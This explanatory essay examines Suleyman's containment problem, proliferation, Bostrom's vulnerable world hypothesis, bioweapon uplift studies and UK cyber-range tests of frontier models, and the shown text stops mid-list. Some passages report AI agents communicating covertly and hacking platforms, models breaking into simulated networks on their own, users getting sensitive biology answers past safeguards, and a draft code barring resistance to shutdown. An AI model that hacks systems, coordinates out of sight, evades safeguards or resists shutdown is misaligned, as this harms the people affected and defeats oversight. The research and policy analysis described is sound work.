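# The containment problem: whether limiting access to powerful technologies can preserve the nation state

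## What the containment problem is

The containment problem is the difficulty of keeping control over a technology once it has begun to spread. The name comes from *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book by Mustafa Suleyman and the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar about artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI. The book is written in the first person as his account, and the argument is usually attributed to him alone.

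Suleyman expects AI and synthetic biology to become cheap and common. He also expects that some of the people who obtain them will do great harm, and that the nation state, which would have to deal with that harm, will be weaker by then. A state, in the sense that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, is the organisation that successfully claims the monopoly on legitimate force in a territory. A nation state is a state whose authority rests on the claim to represent one people, though Suleyman, like most authors in this debate, uses the term loosely for any modern state. The Coming Wave's *Glossary*, on the book's website, calls the arrangement between citizens and state a "grand bargain", in which citizens leave the use of force to the state and expect order and public services in return.

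In the third chapter of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman defines containment as an "overarching ability" to control technologies, limit them and, where necessary, shut them down at any stage, from the laboratory to the market. The publisher reprinted part of the chapter as *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025). By this definition, a society that never shuts down a technology can still have containment if it is able to do so. The problem is that technologies spread widely and have effects their makers did not foresee, such as the damage refrigerator manufacturers did to the ozone layer. These two parts of the problem need different remedies, because limiting who has a technology does not make its effects predictable, and people may understand a widespread technology quite well.

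### Why technologies spread

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more holders, and Suleyman regards it as normal for useful inventions. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that almost every foundational technology follows a "seemingly immutable law" by which it gets cheaper and easier to use and eventually spreads everywhere. In *Containment for AI* (2024), Suleyman restated the law without the "almost". His standard example is the printing press. Europe had one in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later.

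In this account, a cheaper tool gains more users, who attract more makers and investment, and competition among the makers lowers the price again. According to a review from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, falling cost is a driver of the whole thesis and at least as important for innovation as scientific breakthroughs. Suleyman also points to rivalry between states, the prospect of very large profits and a research culture in which scientists publish openly, all of which make it harder for any single party to hold back. A government that gives up a military or commercial advantage cannot count on its rivals to do the same, so he thinks voluntary moratoriums are unlikely.

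The historical law is weaker than it looks because inventions earn the label "foundational" largely by spreading, so a survey of foundational technologies will turn up few that stayed rare. Suleyman does consider nuclear weapons, but calls them at best "a very partial and uneasy exception". Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, reviewing the book in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), add that professional historians of technology would find the image of successive waves simplistic. The argument from incentives is stronger because it does not depend on the survey. By that argument, technologies should spread wherever costs keep falling and nobody can restrain competitors, and one can check those conditions for each technology.

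### Four features of AI and synthetic biology

Earlier technologies also spread, and societies mostly coped. Suleyman and Bhaskar give four reasons to expect more trouble this time.

The first is general use, which Suleyman calls "omni-use" in the book. The older term, dual-use, describes technology that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a machine that prints DNA can help a vaccine researcher or somebody assembling a pathogen. Suleyman wants a stronger word because AI has an open-ended range of uses, nearly all of them harmless. Any control on the dangerous uses therefore tends to restrict much ordinary activity too. A review in Issues in Science and Technology quotes him as expecting containment of such a technology to be "much harder than containing a constrained, single-task technology".

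Fast improvement, which Suleyman calls hyper-evolution, makes rules go out of date. In early 2024, he put the growth in computation used to train large AI models at a billionfold over a decade. His own assessments also show the pace. In September 2023, he told Axios (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*) that he saw no "real harm at this stage", because chatbots could say alarming things but not do much. Three years later, *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety* (Herrera, 2026) reported that he was describing models that write flawless code and break into computer systems.

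Suleyman uses "asymmetry" to mean that a small party can hurt a far larger one at little cost. His main example, recounted in SuperSummary's study guide, is a loose group of Ukrainian software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers who in 2022 fitted small explosives to drones, destroyed Russian vehicles and a supply base, and helped turn back an advancing army. The example only partly fits his thesis. Cheap equipment did beat expensive equipment, but the group included soldiers and fought on the side of a state, so it was hardly a non-state actor (a person, group or company acting without a government's authority). Suleyman's larger fear, a lone person with an engineered pathogen, needs separate evidence.

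The last feature is that systems are growing more autonomous. They act with less and less human direction, so a technology may escape the control of its holder as well as the state. This was mostly a forecast in 2023, but it no longer is. Herrera describes swarms of AI agents that communicated covertly with one another and hacked online platforms, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

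Of these features, asymmetry is the main reason to restrict access, because each additional holder may be able to do serious damage. The others make restriction harder. General use means that restricting a technology also limits its beneficial uses, and fast improvement shortens the time for which a restriction works. Autonomy raises a separate difficulty, because limits on who may have a system don't help once it escapes its authorised holder.

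### The dilemma

If the technologies spread freely, Suleyman and Bhaskar expect a growing risk of catastrophe from engineered pandemics, immense cyberattacks or automated wars. They grant that each may be improbable but argue that even a slim chance demands attention. To remove the risk, governments would have to know what people are doing with widely available tools, which means monitoring everyone to find a few dangerous users. Suleyman also rejects doing without the technologies, because he thinks stagnant societies tend to collapse and sees no other way to deal with problems such as climate change and ageing populations. That leaves a "narrow path" between openness and closure, which he expects to get narrower as the tools become cheaper.

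On that path he leans towards closure. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a wiki page of extracts from the book, he accepts "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders", but admits that he is not always sure where the right balance lies.

The two dangers are more closely linked than the image of a path suggests. Suleyman told Axios that AI would "turbocharge surveillance" by autocratic governments. A policy that kept powerful AI away from private persons but left it with governments would reduce the danger of private persons causing a catastrophe, but not the danger of surveillance, which it might well increase.

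### "Not possible" and "must be possible"

The book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", the thirteenth is titled "Containment Must Be Possible", and the fourteenth sets out ten steps towards containment. Issues in Science and Technology estimates that about three-quarters of the text supports the claim that containment is not possible.

Strictly speaking, they do not contradict each other. "Must" here expresses how much depends on containment, and an urgent need for something is not evidence that it can be achieved. Suleyman more or less concedes this when he writes that nobody yet has a plan and that he would like nothing better than to be proved wrong. The most coherent reading is that he thinks the spread can be slowed, "at least for some period of time and in some areas", but not stopped for good. Slowing it is useful if it lengthens the adaptation window, the time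 a society has to build defences between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

His reviewers in Issues in Science and Technology still find many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". Their main example is his call for an Apollo programme on AI safety. Landing on the moon was a daunting but well-defined task. They argue that an international safety programme would be a "wicked problem", closer to ending poverty than to building a rocket. This is a strong objection to the plan as a whole, but a weaker one to single measures that aim only at delay.

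### What containment does and does not include

Suleyman borrowed the word "containment" from George F. Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed early in the Cold War to hold the Soviet Union behind its borders by military, economic and cultural pressure. Suleyman likes the breadth of that policy but rejects its aim of containing a rival country. He wants a balance of power between people and their tools. In practice, containing a technology is hard to separate from containing a country. The measures he has in mind include export controls, which require a licence before goods, software or know-how pass to foreigners, and the American controls on advanced chips target China.

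To contain technology in general, he proposes a set of technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms that reinforce one another. He does not use "containment" to mean running an AI system on computers with no connection to the outside world, though he writes that some things, including rogue AI malware and engineered pathogens, do need to be sealed off.

Access restriction is the part of containment that covers who may obtain or use a technology. Suleyman cited civil aviation to Axios as a containment success. Aircraft are all over the world and millions of people fly in them, yet "an extremely strict licensing regime" keeps them very safe. That regime restricts who may build and fly an airliner, but its purpose was never to keep air travel rare, so a technology can be widespread and still contained in his sense. Restricting access can also fail to contain a technology if the authorised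 holders cause the harm.

Most of the ten steps concern parts of containment other than restricting access. The table lists them in the P2P Foundation's order. The last column classifies them by whether they restrict access, using the definition just given; Suleyman does not sort them this way.

| Step | What Suleyman proposes | Restricts access? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | Governments and companies fund concrete measures against harm and loss of control | No |
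| 2. Audits | Outsiders check that the safety measures work | No |
| 3. Choke points | Slow development to give regulators and defenders time | Yes |
| 4. Makers | Responsible developers, critics among them, build in controls from the start | No |
| 5. Businesses | Companies adopt structures that join profit to public purpose | No |
| 6. Governments | States build technology themselves, regulate it and soften its effects | In part, through licences |
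| 7. Alliances | Countries agree on treaties and harmonise their laws | In part, where a treaty limits who may hold a capability |
| 8. Culture | Developers share their failures openly and learn from them | No |
| 9. Movements | The public sets priorities and presses for containment | No |
| 10. Coherence | All the other steps support one another | No |

A choke point is a stage of production that few suppliers control, where a government can cut off access. The sixth step includes licences. In 2023 Suleyman wanted governments to license powerful AI systems, and he suggested to Axios that they could apply the thinking behind export controls to limit who develops these systems at home. He was then running Inflection AI, which such a rule might have covered. The steps also conflict to some degree. The eighth needs developers to tell each other more about what went wrong, but an account of a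 failure can also serve as instructions for repeating it.

The effect of a restriction on AI depends largely on what it covers. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the term comes to refer to newer systems while older ones stay in use. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and its developer has no practical way to recall them. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still choose vetted access, which allows only users who have been checked to use a capability.

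### How Suleyman's use of the word changed

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman, by then at Microsoft, used "contain" to mean "secure and control" and paired it with "align", which he explained as making a system care enough about humans not to harm them. He was writing about superintelligence, AI that goes far beyond human performance, and worried that such a system would keep improving itself, so that people would have to contain it "constantly, in perpetuity". He still considered proliferation, noting that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part and that "crazy garage tinkerers" would add to the difficulty. But he now wanted mainly to contain the AI system itself, and he proposed doing so by designing AI for particular fields such as medicine, with real limits on its autonomy.

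This narrower containment solves a different problem. A system that obeys its owner perfectly will obey a criminal owner too, so controlling AI systems doesn't settle who should have them. A developer's decision not to build or release a model bears on both problems. Suleyman moved towards that position in a December 2025 interview with Bloomberg. TelecomTalk reported that he called containment and alignment "red lines" to satisfy before the release of any superintelligent tool. LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman warns industry against rushing AI development* reports that in January 2026 he ranked containment ahead of alignment.

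Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that September. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Suleyman also told Herrera that AI companies should disclose to responsible third parties how capable their models are, which is close to the audits of his second step. By the end of November, he had made alignment his condition for building a model at all. *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (The News International, 2026) quoted him from an interview with Axios as saying "if we can't align it we should not build it".

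## How cheaper technology is said to weaken the state

Suleyman and Bhaskar want containment partly for the sake of the nation state. They spread their reasoning over several chapters of *The Coming Wave*, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Citizens accept the state's monopoly on force because the state gives them security and services in return.
2. Cheap, capable tools give small groups, and perhaps single persons, powers that only states used to have.
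3. Once small groups have those powers, the state can no longer protect its citizens from them.
4. A state that cannot protect its citizens loses their consent, and then it either fails or keeps control through mass surveillance.
5. Restricting access to the tools would keep the powers away from small groups, so the rest would not follow.

The first premise is the grand bargain, to which Suleyman and Bhaskar devote their ninth chapter.

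Suleyman defended the claim about small groups on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in the week the book came out. If companies kept openly releasing every new generation of frontier models, he said, small groups "or maybe even individuals" would gain "state-like powers". He meant models two to four orders of magnitude beyond those of 2023, and he did not object to the release of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of that year. He compared this to social media, which gave anyone with enough followers the reach of a 1990s newspaper without the licence or the accountability. The comparison suits influence better than force, because social media ended publishers' hold on broadcasting but did not take police and armies away from states.

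The state may still be able to protect people from small groups that become very powerful, because it can buy the same tools and can usually afford more of them. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that cheaper technology helps attackers more than defenders. Suleyman and Bhaskar also expect some of the power to pass to small states. That would upset the order among states without weakening the state as a form of government.

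### Facts and values

Most of the argument depends on factual questions, however hard they are to answer: whether small groups are gaining power, whether states can defend against them, and whether restricting access to technology would work.

The claims about acceptance and consent can be read as factual or moral, and only the factual reading predicts that states will fail. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, in *Violence and the Law*, distinguished de facto authority, the ability to get one's claims to authority accepted, from de jure authority, the right to command and to be obeyed. A government can have the first without the second. If Suleyman means that people stop obeying a state that fails to protect them, one can check this against how people have behaved after wars and terrorist attacks. If he means that such a state no longer deserves obedience, he is making a moral claim, and evidence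 about behaviour cannot refute it.

The case for restriction also needs two value judgements that the five premises leave out. The first is that the nation state is worth preserving, or at least better than whatever would replace it. The second is that a lower risk of disaster justifies keeping useful tools from many people who would never misuse them. Neither is unreasonable, but someone who rejects either one could accept all five premises and still oppose restriction.

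The reviewers for NDU Press suspect that the nation state is not Suleyman's real concern. They argue that no single state could expect to contain the spread of technology alone, so the policy that follows is international. But governments would still have to be able to enforce an international agreement at home, so the condition of the state still matters.

### From foreign missiles to private attackers

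The fear that a new weapon will make the state useless is much older than AI. After watching the first balloon ascent at Paris in 1783, Benjamin Franklin asked in a letter what prince could afford enough troops to guard his country against ten thousand men coming down from the clouds. The political scientist John Herz quoted the letter in a note to *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), where he wrote that the meaning and function of the "basic protective unit", the sovereign nation state, had become doubtful.

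*John H. Herz* (Stirk, 2005) sets out the theory behind that doubt. Herz thought that a state's authority over a territory rested on a "hard shell" of defences that outsiders could not easily penetrate. He drew on the philosopher Leibniz, who held that a sovereign could constrain his subjects and that no superior power could constrain him in the same way. Herz thought that blockades, foreign propaganda and aerial bombing had already weakened the shell before nuclear weapons bypassed it.

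Herz thus tied the existence of the state to its ability to protect, as Suleyman does, but the attackers Herz had in mind were other states. A government with no defence against a superpower's missiles can still police its own streets, so Herz's argument does not show that it would lose control at home.

In *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) took back some of his earlier ideas. By Stirk's account, he called the 1957 essay somewhat rash and pointed to signs of a "new territoriality". For example, intercontinental missiles had made foreign military bases less important. He still feared that it was almost too late for this recovery and that the alternative was "genuine, raw chaos". In 1978 he added that welfare had helped to legitimise Western states, while most poorer countries had skipped that phase. This matters for the bargain because a state that pays pensions and runs schools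 may keep its citizens' consent after it has failed to protect them.

*The territorial trap*, a later contribution to the debate Herz began, criticizes scholars for arguing over whether the territorial state would survive or disappear while neglecting how its role changed. The same criticism applies to Suleyman's choice between failure and mass surveillance, because a state might also survive while protecting people from some dangers and not others.

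In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the investment writer James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of The Times, argued that microprocessors let smaller groups use violence effectively. They predicted that criminal gangs would escape state control. People would earn and keep their money online behind encryption, and governments would lose 50% to 70% of their capacity to tax. The weakened state would use violence, "often of a covert and arbitrary kind", against its own citizens before it broke up into smaller jurisdictions.

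The Sovereign Individual already contains most of Suleyman's argument, including the claim that the state gets harsher as it gets weaker. But Davidson and Rees-Mogg largely welcomed the outcome, which they thought would free talented people from politics, so they would not have wanted his remedy. The two pairs of authors make similar forecasts but support opposite policies because they disagree about whether the nation state is worth keeping.

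The book did badly as a forecast. In *Sovereign Nonsense*, the economist Glen Weyl (2022) pointed out that it had predicted Belgium, Canada and Italy would soon break up, and none of them had. Government revenue had also hardly changed as a share of national income in rich countries. These failures count mainly against the part of the argument about money, and are weaker evidence about violence because the tools Suleyman has in mind are newer.

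Wittes and Blum (2015), in *The Future of Violence*, saw a similar shift of power to individuals and worried about what it meant for liberal government. Benjamin Wittes edits Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and Gabriella Blum teaches law at Harvard. They describe the Enlightenment case for the liberal state as the idea that people give up some liberty to a power that can protect them, which makes their remaining liberty meaningful. If computers, drones and biotechnology let anybody attack anybody from anywhere, the state may no longer be able to provide that protection. They argue that governments that cannot protect people will lose their legitimacy.

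Wittes and Blum also explain why good policing at home may not be enough. Borders no longer define what a state has to defend or how far its authority reaches, so individuals abroad could attack even a state with perfect control over its own population. But Wittes and Blum write of "many-to-many threats and defenses", and the defences matter as much as the threats. If software companies and other private parties do much of the defending, people may be fairly safe even though the state cannot protect them by itself. It is less clear whether they would still feel they owed the state anything.

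According to American University's *The Future of Violence Book Review*, the book's technical examples were outdated within six years, but its discussion of governance was not. The reviewer criticized Wittes and Blum for recommending more international policing without explaining how liaison bodies such as Interpol could become effective operational ones.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the danger most precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though he writes about civilisation rather than the state. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

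His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

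- Limited capacity for preventive policing: states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it.
- Limited capacity for global governance: there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states' vital security interests are at stake.
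- Diverse motivations: many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

To show how these combine, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Scientists could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have removed all the materials. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred or delusion, for ransom, or to see what would happen. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce.

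Suleyman argues that the state once kept its side of the bargain with its citizens and is now losing the ability to do so. Bostrom's account is different, because in it states have never been able to stop every determined person, and their citizens were safe from home-made nuclear bombs because such bombs were impossible to make.

The more a single use of a technology destroys, the harder the technology can be to use and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same team could release a pathogen that killed billions. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

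In *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, Scott Shapiro (2023) expects ordinary law and public disapproval to slow the most disturbing uses of new technology. His example is the Chinese scientist who revealed in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and Shapiro knew of no similar case since. This is good evidence about scientists, who have careers to lose and usually want credit for their work, but little evidence about the apocalyptic residual, who by definition accept severe consequences for themselves.

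Bostrom thinks limiting access, for example through background checks in some laboratories, gives partial protection against some "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. General protection, he thinks, would require real-time worldwide surveillance. Limiting access would not help if striking first with nuclear weapons gave a country an advantage, because ordinary governments might then do it.

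Bostrom's hypothesis is also hard to use in defence of the nation state, because protecting civilisation could require states to give up sovereignty. Weak global governance is one of the three parts of the default condition he describes, and it exists largely because sovereign states do not accept a higher authority. He writes that people who value living in a sovereign state might reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative were something like a nuclear holocaust.

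### The arithmetic of many hands

Bostrom says that if a bomb were easy to make, somebody would use it, and that this almost follows from the law of large numbers. If a randomly chosen person has a small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, a large enough group will almost certainly include some who do.

A simple model makes the point precisely. Suppose that N people have access to a technology and that each of them, independently of the others, has probability p of causing a disaster within some period. The chance that one given person causes no disaster is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

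1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is one in a million. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 63% with a million holders and about 1% with ten thousand. A million holders would cause one disaster per period on average, but some periods would have two or three and others none, so the chance is less than 100%.

When p is small, the result is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), which depends only on p multiplied by N. The table gives the chance of at least one disaster for several combinations of p and N.

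| People with access | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in 1 million | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 10 million | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If p is one in a million, a disaster is still more likely than not after a government cuts the number of holders from ten million to one million. Only further cuts reduce the risk much. The risk also accumulates over time. If p is a yearly figure, ten thousand holders give a 1% chance of disaster in one year, about 10% in a decade and 26% in thirty years.

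The value of one in a million for p is only an illustration. A tenfold error in p changes the answer as much as a tenfold change in the number of holders, so a limit on holders that looks safe for one value of p in the table can be useless for another.

### What the model leaves out

The value of p should include only the risk that access adds, since some people could cause a disaster without the new tool. Suleyman made this point about Llama 2 when he told 80,000 Hours that much of the dangerous knowledge was already on the web, and that we therefore have to ask what new risk the model created.

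The formula also doesn't account for the size of each disaster. The chance of at least one release is the right measure for a pathogen that could kill billions, but it would take hundreds of attacks to devastate civilisation with bombs that each destroy one city. If all of the world's roughly eight billion people could make such a bomb and one in a million did, there would be about 8,000 attacks. At the same rate, a million people able to make one would produce about one attack, which would be horrific but would not devastate civilisation.

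Defences lower either p or the harm that follows an attempt. In the table, making an attack ten times less likely to succeed does exactly as much good as removing nine-tenths of the holders. Bostrom notes that a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes reasonably affordable, although protection against nuclear weapons may never become so. Some of the people with access will build the defences, so a restriction that shuts them out can lower N but raise p.

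The model assumes that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's, which is unlikely. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack by an individual, the idea would occur to people everywhere. Copycats make further disasters more likely without changing the chance of the first, so p would be higher under a restriction introduced only after the first attack.

A shared technical fault has a different effect. Suppose the only danger is a one-in-a-million chance that a flaw makes every copy of an AI system cause a disaster at once. Each holder's risk is the same as before, but with a million holders the chance of at least one disaster drops from 63% to one in a million. If it does happen, a million disasters occur together. Cutting the number of holders would then reduce the damage without making the event less likely.

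Finally, most people would never try to cause a disaster, but a few might try hard. Suppose that among a million holders only ten are dangerous, and that each of those has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster. The overall chance is about 65%, close to the answer from the simple model. If a government cuts the million to ten thousand at random, it will probably remove all ten, and the chance falls to about 1%. If it instead uses a licensing test that all ten can pass, the chance stays at 65% even though 99% of the holders have lost access. If it could identify the ten, it could let everyone else keep access.

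Limiting a technology to fewer people therefore helps only if the dangerous ones are among those who lose access. High prices and difficult paperwork mostly deter casual users. Bostrom cites al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he describes both as well resourced. A restriction that worked mainly by raising costs would have stopped many hobbyists before it stopped either group.

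## Whether small groups gain the power to do state-sized harm

Suleyman and Bhaskar's claim that cheap tools will give small groups the powers of a state is mostly a prediction, but private groups have acquired powerful weapons before. *Power to the People* (2020), by the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, examines which technologies terrorists and insurgents adopt. It contrasts "closed" technological revolutions, such as nuclear weapons, in which states and elites keep a capability to themselves, with "open" ones, in which anyone can buy and adapt a technology. Violent groups tend to pick tools that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and no longer cutting-edge. Cronin argues that the spread of such tools has shifted power away from states. Her two main cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle.

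### Dynamite, rifles and drones

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for use in mining and construction. Anarchists and other revolutionaries soon adopted it, and Cronin traces bombings in 52 countries between 1867 and 1934. Attacks became more frequent as the price fell, which is consistent with Suleyman's account of cheaper technology. In a review of Cronin's book, Luigi Lonardo objected that she never really explains how availability leads to violence. Price was also not the only thing that changed in those decades.

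The bombers killed heads of state, including Tsar Alexander II of Russia in 1881, but the Russian monarchy lasted another 36 years and fell during the First World War. Cronin thinks the bombings contributed to the conditions that led to that war. Britain responded to Irish republican bombings with a new explosives law in 1883 and a police branch for political violence, which left the state with more power than before.

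The Kalashnikov did more damage to governments. The Soviet Union first kept the rifle secret, then handed it out to allies and proxy forces, and Cronin links its spread to a rise in the success rate of insurgents after 1945. Many of those insurgents were fighting colonial rule, and when they won, they founded states, including Mozambique, which put the rifle on its flag. The weapon therefore helped to break up empires while adding to the number of nation states. In Somalia, by contrast, militias with cheap rifles helped to overthrow the government in 1991, and no government has controlled the whole territory since. But the same rifle is common in many countries whose governments survived, so the condition of the state beforehand must matter a good deal.

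The record on commercial drones is short and mixed. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, but still lost the city. Syrian rebels used drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and then set up their own government. In Ukraine, the drone effort that volunteers began with hobby equipment has become a state-funded industry, and Russia has built one too.

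The groups that toppled governments in these cases had thousands of fighters and wanted to govern. In a scholarly roundtable on Cronin's book, Deborah Avant criticized its assumption that states supply order while non-state actors bring anarchy, because it leaves out how technology helps states do harm. None of this settles what would happen with a more destructive weapon. An armed group needs many members to do a great deal of damage because one rifle or one stick of dynamite kills few people. Suleyman fears that biology might remove that need.

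### Why biological weapons have been hard to make

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that Bostrom cites, seemed to have most of what an attacker needs: thousands of followers, assets usually estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, members with scientific training and a leader who preached the end of the world. In the early 1990s it tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but there is no evidence that those attempts killed anybody. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and injured thousands. The biological programme failed because the group lacked competence, even though it had plenty of money and motive. This is a single case from before the web was in common use, but it is the best-known example of a rich private group seriously trying to use such weapons.

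In *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024), Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology divides the route to a biological weapon into planning and physical execution. Batalis notes that much of the information needed for planning is already public, because scientists publish their work so that others can repeat it. A chatbot may make that information easier to use, but an attacker still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

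That work depends partly on tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. It ranges from steady hands to an expert's sense of why an experiment has gone wrong. Sceptics about AI and bioterrorism often treat tacit knowledge as the main barrier, since a chatbot can only give advice.

Researchers at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, think the barrier is lower than this suggests. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people lump together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn routine laboratory work in days to months, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They say the simplest forms of misuse need only routine skills, which many people already have. American universities alone awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine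 in 2022.

If Jia and colleagues are right, biological attacks are rare more because few people want to commit them than because few people have the skill. That would be a weaker protection than it sounds, because a tool that teaches laboratory skills raises the number of capable people (N in the previous section) and makes it more likely that the few with bad intentions are among them. Aum's failure is some evidence against Jia and colleagues' view, though, because the cult had trained people.

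### What the uplift studies found

Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using other available means. Researchers measure it by giving the same task to people with an AI model and to a comparison group without one.

Early trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compares them. In one of Anthropic's trials in 2025, the group with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the control group, and the group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. Two larger studies followed in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance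 in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's laboratory trial, 2025 | 8 | People without the model | No evidence of uplift |
| Laboratory pilot, 2025 | 10 | 5 of the 10, without AI | AI group did better, but too few people to be sure |
| Zhang and colleagues, on computers | 57 novices | Internet only | AI group 4.16 times as accurate |
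| Hong and colleagues, in a laboratory | 153 novices | Internet only | 5.2% of the AI group finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |

The two large studies used models of about the same age, so most of the gap between their results must come from the tasks. Zhang and colleagues set problems that a person can solve by reading and reasoning. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

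Hong and colleagues had novices work unsupervised on tasks that together model making a virus, using a harmless one. All participants had the internet, and one group also had AI models without safety filters. Few people in either group finished. The AI group was more likely to get through the intermediate steps, and when the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success, more than doubling it, or anything in between. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

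A later analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the novices' only obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. At one planning stage, which needed only a computer, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded at the hands-on stage that followed, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29.

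The 29 may have been more able than the other participants, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes and work better with badly worded requests. They expect a new trial with these models to find more uplift. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do now.

AI companies' risk ratings for their own models have moved in the same direction. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 trials contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections of AI Safety Level 3. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November 2026 and found it highly capable in biology, though its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump. OpenAI's top rating for that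 model is for cyber attack, where laboratory work is not an obstacle.

### AI models that break into networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended simulated network, in three of ten attempts. It was the first model to complete the attack.

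AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

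The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was $168 and 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The best run cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out:

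- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching it or responding.
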